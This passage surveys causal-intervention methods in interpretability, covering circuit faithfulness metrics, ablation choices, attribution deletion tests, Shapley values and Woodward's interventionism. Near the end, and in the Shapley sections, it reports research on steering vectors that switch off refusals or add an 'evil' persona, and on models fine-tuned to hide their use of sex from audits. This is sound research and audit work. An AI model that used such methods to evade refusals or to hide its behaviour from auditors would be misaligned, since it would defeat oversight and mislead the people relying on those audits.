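At 10%, variance-based pruning and affine merging both scored at least 0.95, with 95% confidence. At 50%, no smaller network of any size could be shown to reach even 0.90. The gap between the two best methods grew from 0.006 to 0.130. With 128 units kept, affine merging led by 0.956 to 0.917 at 10% but trailed by 0.483 to 0.493 at 50%, though the second difference is well within the margin of error.

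A 10% swap takes about 26 of the 256 units from the other image, and a 50% swap takes about 128, which makes the layer an even mixture of two digits. The scores may be lower at 50% because no digit produces the edited states, but Asiaee did not measure how far those states lay from natural ones. A mixture of two digits may also lie close to the boundary between two answers, where even a small error in the smaller network changes the prediction. That alone could make the 50% test harder.

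The choice of disagreement measure also affected the score, but only under severe edits. Asiaee compared three measures: whether the predicted digits differ, how much the output probabilities differ (a clipped Kullback–Leibler divergence), and a clipped distance between the outputs. When the swap probability was 20% or less, all three gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99 with overlapping intervals. At 50%, comparing digits gave 0.674 and comparing probabilities gave 0.578, and their intervals did not overlap.

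Asiaee recommends reporting scores for a small family of intervention distributions, from weak to strong. Asiaee also notes that the paper's confidence intervals measure only how precisely a researcher has estimated θ for a given measure and a given Π. They can't establish that this θ captures the mechanism of interest, or that the smaller network has the right causal structure.

### What moves a circuit's faithfulness

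The best-known circuit is for a task in which GPT-2 small has to choose between the names Mary and John. Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in 2023 and reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. They also compared the methods of seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two used the same one.

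Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that contained three different names. Miller and colleagues instead inserted outputs from individual prompts of that kind, and faithfulness was lower. The difference was statistically clear when they ablated whole components (nodes) but not when they ablated connections (edges). Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores than node ablation. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit description specifies, also lowered the scores.

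Faithfulness also rose steadily as the number of prompts in the average grew. Sample size is part of the edit here because it changes the value that the researcher inserts, whereas it usually affects only precision.

One of these tests, which ablated edges at specific token positions, gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues regard it as the closest match to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favour of the right name is larger in the ablated network than in the intact one. This can happen if the removed parts were reducing that difference. If the circuit adds 4 to the logit difference and everything else subtracts 1, the intact network has a difference of 3, and removing everything else leaves 4, or 133%. McGrath and colleagues found in another model that late MLP layers often lower the leading answer's logit. The score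 can also exceed 100% because the edit changes how the circuit's own heads respond, and the score alone can't distinguish between these two causes.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues later divided first and got substantially higher figures, with scores for a few prompts reaching tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average while reproducing the model's behaviour poorly on many prompts, because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low.

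Another circuit, in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, shows why the substitute can matter so much. It handles prompts that ask which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model removed the evidence about the sport and left accuracy near 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resample ablation reduced accuracy to 0% because the donor prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so its activations supplied evidence for a wrong answer.

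Miller and colleagues argue that a model has no single correct circuit that some tests measure better than others. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from code, so its algorithm was known. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information from the input to an attention head, but the head uses only the token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves the position information intact because the donor has the same positions, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and concluded that three automatic search methods, which relied on resample ablation, failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as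 the correct answer instead, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

Both circuits are right, but for different tasks, since the task includes working out the token positions under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, where they are given. For the GPT-2 circuit, Miller and colleagues similarly recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation to those who take that prediction as given.

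### Circuit tests since 2024

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also examined the difference between components and connections, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers extracted circuits separately for rare and common words, then tested the connections that the circuits for all conditions shared. When they preserved only those connections, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they also preserved every other outgoing connection of the same components, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.85.

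The finer test gave lower scores here but higher ones in the GPT-2 experiments. One likely reason is that the measures differ. Cutting connections that oppose the answer can raise a logit difference above its original value, but accuracy can barely rise in models that already get nearly every case right. The effect of changing Π therefore depends on Y, so researchers can't correct old scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

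Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared resample, mean and zero ablation. They took the connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band, added them to the shared core, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band. In the model with 410 million parameters, the gain was 0.450 with resample ablation, 0.361 with mean ablation and 0.001 with zero ablation. With resample ablation, these connections helped their own band more than the others by a small but statistically significant amount in every model. With mean ablation this advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it was at most 0.012. The researchers conclude that the advantage probably comes from the resampling rather than from real specialisation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because zero ablation pushed the larger models close to chance, which left little room for any advantage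 to appear.

Benchmarks address the problem by giving every method the same test. Barez and colleagues describe the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of 2025, which ranks methods for finding circuits by combining their faithfulness scores across tasks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the best average performer on MIB is a version of EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. But on their own copying task, EAP-IG circuits reached accuracies of 0.02 to 0.24, compared with 0.42 to 0.96 for circuits of the same size from ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time. The comparison favours ACDC because its circuits set the sizes, and EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to recover half of the model's accuracy. A shared test makes scores comparable, but the ranking is specific to that test's tasks, edits and measure.

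In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) report more than one score for the same attention heads. They gave a 410-million-parameter Pythia model long strings of the symbols B and C, and measured how changing the number of each shifted the model's preference between two answer words. Their removal score is the share of this shift that disappears when they set the chosen heads' outputs to zero. Their recovery score measures how closely inserting the heads' average outputs from strings with the other count reproduces the shift, with a penalty for overshooting.

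For strings in random order, Li and colleagues' method found sets of about seven heads with a removal score of 0.866 and a recovery score of 0.823. A baseline that selected heads by sensitivity alone scored 0.895 on removal and 0.716 on recovery. In all four orderings of the symbols, the baseline was better on removal and the new method was better on recovery, so neither was better overall. In separate runs, the researchers tried eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs and reported the lowest score. The minimum was 0.81 for removal and 0.84 for recovery in one ordering, and 0.52 and 0.57 in another. All the minima were positive, so the heads mattered under all eight replacements, but how much they mattered depended on the replacement.

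### Deleting parts of the input

A similar problem arose earlier with attribution maps, which score each pixel or word of an input by its importance to the network's answer. A common test deletes the highest-scoring parts, usually by painting pixels black or replacing words with a blank token, and measures the drop in accuracy. An image full of black patches is unlike the training images, so the drop reflects both the loss of useful information and the effect of an unfamiliar image. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) found that plain deletion sometimes rated completely random maps above good ones.

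One fix, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new network on images with the highlighted pixels already deleted, so that the patches are no longer unfamiliar. However, the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. If a map highlights the outline of a dog, the black region is shaped like a dog, and the new network can learn from that shape.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning a copy of the network on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, so the training masks do not depend on any map. They then delete only a random portion of the highlighted parts, and never more than was missing from the training inputs. To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to maps from established techniques. The noisier map should always rank lower, so the correct order is known. In the table, −1 means the test recovered this order exactly and +1 means it reversed the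 order.

| Images and source of the maps | Plain deletion | ROAR | Partial deletion | Partial deletion with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order, doing worse than the plain deletion it was meant to improve on. Deleting less alone fixed three of the four cases, and fine-tuning made a visible difference only in the fourth. On two text datasets, plain deletion recovered the order perfectly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to language models being robust to missing words, so the size of the problem depends on the network as well as the edit.

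Retraining and fine-tuning also change which network is being studied. ROAR estimates how much a new network can learn from the pixels that remain, but the original network may not have used information that the new one learns to use. The fine-tuned copy is closer to the original, but it is still a different network.

*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) keeps the network unchanged and changes the substitute. It computes small changes to the input that increase the network's error, then copies the altered values into the highlighted parts only. It compares this substitute with setting values to zero and with filling gaps from neighbouring values, on images, sound and recordings of brain activity. In each of six domains, the attribution method ranked most faithful under the new substitute differed from the one ranked first under either older substitute. The two older substitutes gave the same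 top method in four domains.

A reliable test should rank attribution methods consistently whether it removes the most or least important parts first. The new substitute was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings, compared with 10 for filling in and 8 for zeros. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistency doesn't rule out bias. Their substitute is also chosen to disrupt the network, so a large drop may show where the network is easiest to fool rather than which information it normally uses.

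Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, reject perturbed inputs altogether. They argue that an explanation's score should stay the same if the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs. They also point out that a researcher can define the perturbations so that a particular attribution method gets a perfect score. Their alternative, AXE, takes the features that an explanation marks as important, finds real cases with similar values of those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for these cases predict its output for the case being explained. In their tests, AXE detected every model whose off-manifold behaviour had been altered to hide its use of a protected attribute such as race. But AXE doesn't edit inputs, so a feature that the model doesn't use can score well if it correlates with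 one that the model does use.

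## Why an off-manifold edit still measures a causal effect

When we set Y₂ to 2 with inputs 3 and 1, the network that returns the larger of two numbers entered a state that no input produces and gave a wrong answer. The edit still raised the output by 1, and it will do so every time it is repeated. Whether this counts as a causal effect depends on which states the network's equations cover and on what an intervention is for.

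### Equations that cover every state

In the causal models of Geiger and colleagues, every mechanism is defined for any combination of values within the variables' ranges, whether or not an input produces it. When no variable depends on itself through a loop, as in an ordinary forward pass, the edited equations have exactly one solution, so each edit gives one output. Subtracting the unedited output from this one gives the effect of that edit on that input, whether the edit is on or off the manifold.

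Their definition of dependence is just as broad. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first can change the second while all other variables stay fixed at some setting, natural or not. The idle unit h₂ in the two-unit network is therefore a parent of the output, because some edits to it change the output.

Pearl requires causal equations to be autonomous. This roughly means that one can disrupt any mechanism without disrupting the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. A neural network meets this requirement even when a researcher sets an activation to thirty times its usual value, because the later layers apply the same weights and functions to whatever they receive. Few other systems allow such confidence about states they have never been in. An economist who fits an equation to years when interest rates stayed between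 2% and 5% can't assume that it will hold at 30%, because people may start to behave differently.

### Cutting a variable off from its usual causes

In the encyclopedia entry, the philosopher James Woodward gives four conditions that a change to X must meet to reveal X's effect on Y. The change must be the only cause of X's value. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not be caused by anything that does. Finally, it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y.

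Setting Y₂ to 2 meets all four conditions. The researcher's code alone determines Y₂, the code writes to no other unit, the value 2 doesn't depend on the inputs, and Y₁ and Y₃ stay at 2 and 4. An edit that kept the state natural would break the last condition, because it would also have to lower Y₁ to 0, as swapping the inputs did. The output would then stay at 3, which is the correct result of changing Y₁ and Y₂ together but doesn't measure what Y₂ alone contributes.

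Medical trials break natural correlations for the same reason. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the people who take it may die more often than others even if it works. A trial is informative because it assigns the drug at random, which removes the link between illness and treatment. Some people then receive a drug that their own doctor would never have given them.

Steering only partly meets the conditions, because an activation still depends on the prompt after a researcher adds a vector to it. This makes the edit a soft intervention, meaning that it is not the only cause of the activation's value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares such edits to an experiment that gives people random amounts of money on top of their existing income. Soft interventions can still reveal causal effects, provided that the added amount is unrelated to the other causes.

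The entry defines the size of X's effect on Y in background circumstances B as the value of Y under do(X = x) minus its value under do(X = x′), with B the same in both cases. B includes the values of Y's other causes. For an edit to one unit, B is the state of the rest of the network on that run. An off-manifold edit gives X a value it would not normally take in that background, which the definition allows.

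### Units that always move together

Suppose that two units always have equal values on natural inputs, and that the output is

a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

for some unknown number a. On every natural input the output equals the shared value, whatever a is. On-manifold edits can't reveal a either, because they have to keep h₁ and h₂ equal. A single off-manifold edit can. With h₁ at 1 and h₂ at 0, the output is a.

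Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare these hypotheses to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, nobody can test whether a network represents them separately. In the two-unit example, each value of a is a separate hypothesis, and an edit that separates the units distinguishes these hypotheses, as the magnet distinguishes the filings.

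The result also shows how the network works on natural inputs. If a is 1, the output on every such input comes entirely through the connection from h₁. This is a natural-mechanism claim, but no on-manifold edit can test it. A researcher could read a from the weights of a network this small, but in a language model many layers may lie between a unit and the output, so edits are often the practical alternative.

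Some causal effects appear only when a researcher edits two variables at once. Let Z = X and Y = 2X − 2Z. Changing X alone never changes Y, because Z changes with X and cancels its effect. But if the researcher holds Z at 0 and sets X to 1, Y becomes 2. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes a total cause, which affects Y when changed alone, from a direct cause, which affects Y when everything else is held fixed. Here X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause. The state with X at 1 and Z at 0 never occurs naturally, so testing for the direct effect requires an off-manifold edit.

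Redundancy creates a similar problem. In an example from the same entry, one gene complex produces a trait while a second stays inactive. Switching off the first activates the second, so the trait remains. A geneticist therefore fixes the second complex in its inactive state before switching off the first. Gong and colleagues used the same logic when they held GPT-2's backup heads at their original outputs. Mueller warns that interpretability methods based on counterfactual edits systematically miss causes when several causes are each sufficient for the same effect.

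### Must an intervention be possible?

Woodward (1997) argued that explanatory relations are those that would in principle support interventions. Philosophers have since disagreed about how strictly to read "in principle". The standard example is the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Moving the moon would probably require another massive object, which would also pull on the oceans and so violate the condition that an intervention affect the outcome only through the cause. So there may be no physically possible way to change only the moon's pull.

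Woodward thinks the claim is still sound, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull alone changed. On this view, an intervention counts as possible if we can use a well-supported theory to describe it coherently and work out its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* add an example from ordinary physics, where people calculate how a system would respond to a force concentrated at a single instant, although presumably no real force is like that.

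Others would drop the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, Alexander Reutlinger proposed in 2012 that we imagine a small miracle that gives X a new value and work out whether Y changes. Luke Glynn made a related proposal in 2013. Woodward replies that this may count too many things as causes. For example, we can write an equation that links an animal's species to whether it is warm-blooded, then switch the species from lizard to kitten, but we have no coherent idea of what it would be to turn a particular lizard into a kitten.

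In the notes to the entry, Woodward reports a further difficulty raised by Christopher Hitchcock. The equation for the tides can also be solved for the moon's pull, given any chosen behaviour of the tides. If setting a variable only meant putting a number into an equation, the tides would be as much a cause of the moon's pull as an effect of it.

In *Interventionism*, Marcellesi argues that Woodward's condition is too permissive. Woodward's 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, defines X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other variables stay fixed, and the intervention need only be logically or conceptually possible. But in some logically possible world, making people take contraceptive pills gives them epilepsy, so the definition falsely implies that the pills cause epilepsy. Marcellesi considers tighter versions of the condition and concludes that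 any version that might work would have to rely on laws of nature, which the theory was supposed to do without.

Edits to a neural network avoid most of this dispute. Researchers routinely make them with a few lines of code, so they meet even a strict requirement of physical possibility. Hitchcock's difficulty doesn't arise, because setting an activation in a late layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, which fixes the direction of cause and effect. Marcellesi's example depends on a free choice among possible worlds, but the network's actual weights determine the result of an edit. Whether some prompt could have produced the same state is a separate question. Woodward's conditions require the value to come from outside the variable's usual causes, so they can hardly also require those causes to be able to produce it.

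However, one objection from this literature does apply to networks. The encyclopedia entry mentions statisticians and epidemiologists who object to causal claims when people could change the supposed cause in several ways with different results. Obesity is a well-known example, since losing weight through exercise and losing it through illness may have opposite effects on health. In a network, "setting unit 412 to 3" describes one edit, but "making the model represent Paris instead of Rome" could mean patching a whole vector, patching a subspace or adding a difference of means. These edits create different states and may have different effects. Asiaee therefore treats the rule that turns a change in a concept into a change in activations as part of the explanation under test. A researcher can correctly measure the effect of editing certain units and still attribute it to the wrong concept.

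### The same argument over input features

People who explain predictions by their input features have a parallel dispute. Many of them use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. The features are the members and the prediction is the winnings. One adds the features in every possible order, records how much the expected prediction changes when each one joins, and averages over the orders. With two features, the value for the first is

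φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

where v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula for φ₂ swaps the two features. A model can't run with a feature missing, so the researcher has to decide how to fill the gap, and the two sides disagree about this.

Marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, draw the missing features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational, draw them from cases that match the known features, so only the marginal method can create inputs that never occur.

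Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose x₁ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₂ always equals x₁, so each feature has mean 0. We want to explain the output f(1, 1) = 1.

| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. When x₂ = 1 is known, the marginal method still draws x₁ as 1 half of the time and as −1 the other half, so the average output is 0. One of the two inputs it uses is (−1, 1), which never occurs in the data. The conditional method infers from x₂ = 1 that x₁ is also 1. The marginal values are therefore

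φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0,

while the conditional values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.

This is a version of an example by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, whose features are 0 or 1. They object that the conditional method gives credit to x₂, a feature that f ignores. Their argument separates the true features of an object in the world from the numbers that somebody enters into the algorithm. The true features may cause one another in complicated ways, but only the entered numbers cause the output. Setting some of them and leaving the rest alone means drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution, so

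E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal method. The draw preserves correlations among the missing features and breaks only those between the missing and the known ones.

The popular SHAP software already used this formula, but for a different reason. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP's v(S) as a conditional expectation, then approximated it with the marginal expectation because the conditional one is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation was the right quantity to begin with, and that later efforts to get closer to the conditional expectation made the method worse.

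Their experiments add less support than the argument does. They used linear functions and defined the true contribution of feature j as its coefficient times x_j minus its mean. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional ones in simulated data with 3 and 10 features and in measurements from smartphone sensors. But for a linear function, this definition is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so conditional values could match it only where they equaled the marginal ones.

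### Hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues favour the conditional method in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021). They illustrate the marginal method with handwritten digits, keeping some pixels from one image and filling in the rest from other images. The resulting images don't look like digits, and Frye and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant to how it treats real ones.

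They mainly argue that many different formulas give the same predictions on all real data. If the data has n features but can vary in only d directions, it satisfies n − d constraints, each of which can be written as an expression equal to 0. Adding any of these expressions to any of the model's n inputs changes the formula without changing its output on the data. All such models have the same conditional values, but their marginal values can differ because those also depend on inputs that violate the constraints.

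Marginal values can hide discrimination. Let x₁ in the worked example be a person's sex and x₂ a perfect proxy for it. A company that uses f = x₁ could switch to f = x₂. Every real person would get the same decision as before, but the marginal value for sex would fall from 1 to 0. The conditional value for sex would be ½ for both models.

Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

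A defender of marginal values can accept all of this, because changing only the entry for sex has no effect on the fine-tuned network's prediction, so the marginal value of zero is correct. The zero becomes misleading when a reader takes it to mean that the network treats men and women alike. However, an auditor can't use conditional values to determine whether the network uses the entry for sex or infers sex from other entries, and the remedy may depend on which it is.

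Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model never uses. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within about five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit and the other features appeared less important, even though it was not an input to the model. This could help reveal proxies for a sensitive attribute that a company has left out of its model, but Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations can do that too.

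In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a person had taken ecstasy. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional values for the original forest. Conditional values therefore describe how much information each feature carries about the outcome. They reflect what any good model could learn from the data, so they may miss what is peculiar to the model under study.

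### Choosing by purpose, and attempts at a middle way

Chen and colleagues argue that the right method depends on the goal. They recommend marginal values for understanding a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world that produced the data, and they tested both uses.

One experiment used a linear model that predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. Each applicant's features were ranked by either marginal or conditional Shapley values, then set to their averages one by one in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. A real applicant who raised their income would probably change other features as well.

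The second test started from measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to put weight on one gene from a correlated group and none on the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. Marginal values improved when they switched to an Elastic Net, a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

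Recent work still divides along these lines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) assigns the marginal version to debugging and discovering mechanisms, and the conditional version to predictive importance. It also reports that Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland argued for conditional values in risk management because marginal values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, likewise warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. Recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP nevertheless use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

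Several proposals try to combine the two approaches. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how the features affect one another, so setting a feature also changes whatever it causes. In the worked example, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ free to vary, and the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each feature gets ½. The method can also separate direct from indirect effects, and the ½ for x₂ would be entirely indirect. But it requires causal knowledge that researchers often lack, and when x₁ causes x₂ it still evaluates the model at (−1, 1).

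*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a second proposal, which keeps the marginal method's interventions but fills in missing features only with values that stay on the manifold. In the worked example, the only value of x₁ that fits with x₂ = 1 is 1, so the attributions are again ½ and ½. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing correlated features with the independent factors behind them, because the two methods agree when features are independent. Here this would leave a single factor with a value of 1. All inputs would be realistic, but the explanation could no longer show which of the two entries the model uses. No method that stays on the data can make that distinction when features are perfectly correlated.

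### From the edited state to natural operation

The choice between marginal and conditional values also arises inside a network. Resample ablation with a random donor corresponds to the marginal method, and drawing donors only from states that match all the unedited activations would correspond to the conditional one. If F is the part of the network after the edit, h the natural activation and h̃ the edited one, the experiment measures F(h̃) − F(h). As with edits to a model's inputs, this difference is exact for the state the researcher created, but using it to explain what F does on natural inputs requires an assumption about F.

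The assumption holds in the network with output a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂. Each unit has the same weight in every state, so the value of a that an off-manifold edit reveals is also correct for natural inputs. The assumption fails in the two-unit network, because setting h₂ to 0 can change the output although h₂ contributes nothing on natural inputs. Woodward requires explanatory relations to be invariant, meaning that they stay the same as other things change. The weight a meets this requirement, but the effect of setting h₂ to 0 does not, since it is 20 when h₁ is 3 and 0 when h₁ is 1.

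Even when A affects B and B affects C, A may also have no effect on C. In an example Mueller borrows, a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the boulder does not cause the survival. Joseph Halpern showed that effects do carry over from A through B to C if every path from A to C passes through B and each value B can take is produced by some value of A. The second condition matters for off-manifold edits. If a researcher shows that B affects the output by setting B to a value that A never produces, A may have no effect on the output even though it affects B.

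*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions needed to infer a mechanism from an effect measured by activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a dormant pathway, and the measure of behaviour must reflect the property of interest. Making the edit does not guarantee that any of these assumptions hold. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish a result on one prompt from a general claim. If an edit turns a harmful answer into a refusal, it would have caused a refusal on that forward pass, but extending the result to other prompts requires a model of the underlying structure.

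On-manifold results have a corresponding limit. Woodward's entry describes a system in which Y is 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, which is X's actual value. In that system, the claim that Y would be 3 if X were anywhere between 1 and 3 is false. An interventionist claim about a range of values has to hold for every value in the range, including values the system never takes on its own. A developer who plans to steer a model by adding large vectors therefore needs to test vectors that large, even if the resulting states are unnatural.

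Grant and colleagues hold that how harmful a divergent state is depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that adding a certain vector makes a model refuse, a change in refusals after adding the vector is direct evidence for it. To claim that the model uses the same direction to refuse ordinary prompts, the researcher also needs evidence that the edited state causes refusal through the same mechanism as natural states.

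## The objection that edited states are unreachable

Some researchers object to activation editing on the grounds that if no input can put a network in the edited state, the experiment describes behavior that will never occur in use. They can accept that the edit had a real causal effect and still deny that the effect matters. The same objection applies to a computer program with a branch that no input triggers. A programmer can use a debugger to jump to that branch and record accurately what it does, but the record won't help explain any output that a user has seen.

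Mishra and colleagues state the objection most precisely. They prove that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce a steered state. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by external stimulation instead of normal motor control. Their main concern is safety research, where people have treated the ease of switching off a model's refusals by steering as a sign that users could do the same with a prompt.

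### Why steering vectors miss

Prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the activations they produce are countable, whereas the space around those activations contains uncountably many points. Adding a randomly drawn vector to a reachable activation will therefore almost surely produce an unreachable one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction.

Real steering vectors are not random. Researchers compute them from the same network's activations, so the two could conceivably line up. The proof deals with this by treating the network's weights Θ as the random quantity. Take two different prompts, steer the network on one of them, and let r̃(Θ) be the steered activation at some position. Let r′(Θ) be a natural activation from the other prompt, and define

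g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − r̃(Θ)‖².

This is 0 exactly when the two activations match. If the network uses smooth functions such as tanh or GELU, g is analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series around every point. (ReLU doesn't qualify, because it has a corner at zero.) An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at −1 and 1, and a randomly drawn x is almost surely neither. So to show that matches have probability zero, we only need to find one choice of weights for which g is not 0.

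Mishra and colleagues build such weights by hand. In the simplest case, positions i and k differ. They set almost every weight to zero, so the network passes its input vectors through unchanged, and they make those vectors depend only on position: P_i at position i, P_k at position k, and zero elsewhere. The steered activation is then P_i + v, and the target is P_k. The steering vector v is a difference of means taken at the last token, so here it depends only on the lengths of the prompts in the two sets. It equals P_k − P_i only if every prompt in the first set has k tokens and every prompt in the second has i, which the paper excludes by assumption. Such a network would be useless, but one example is enough for the argument. Further constructions cover the cases where i = k.

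This argument covers one pair of prompts. There are only countably many pairs, and a countable union of probability-zero events also has probability zero, so almost surely no prompt matches. To extend the result from random initial weights to trained ones, Mishra and colleagues rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations and that a finite amount of training preserves this.

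A researcher could instead build the steering vector by subtracting the current activation from a natural one in another prompt. Adding this vector reproduces the natural activation at that token. But steering adds the same vector at the next token, where the two runs generally differ by some other amount, and the same kind of proof shows that the activations almost surely don't match there. Using a new vector at every token would avoid this, but it would amount to copying in the other prompt's residual stream.

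The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so collisions remain possible in principle. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a model with weights compressed to 4 bits and saw the same pattern, but they leave the question of when collisions occur to future work.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

The experiments used three small chat models of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers tested one steering vector, which suppressed refusals, on ten harmful requests, and another, which gave the model an "evil" persona, on ten open-ended questions.

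The first search used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. On natural activations, the distance to the correct token's activation was almost 0, and SipIt recovered the prompts. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because even the closest token's activation was far from a match. This failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activation at the first position depends on only one token, so a match would have required the steering vector to equal the difference between two single-token activations.

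When Mishra and colleagues accepted the closest token at each position, they usually got back the original prompt, even with strong steering. Without steering, the model behaved normally on that prompt. The steered state was therefore not close to another prompt that would have produced the steered behaviour, at least among the prompts of equal length that this step-by-step search could find.

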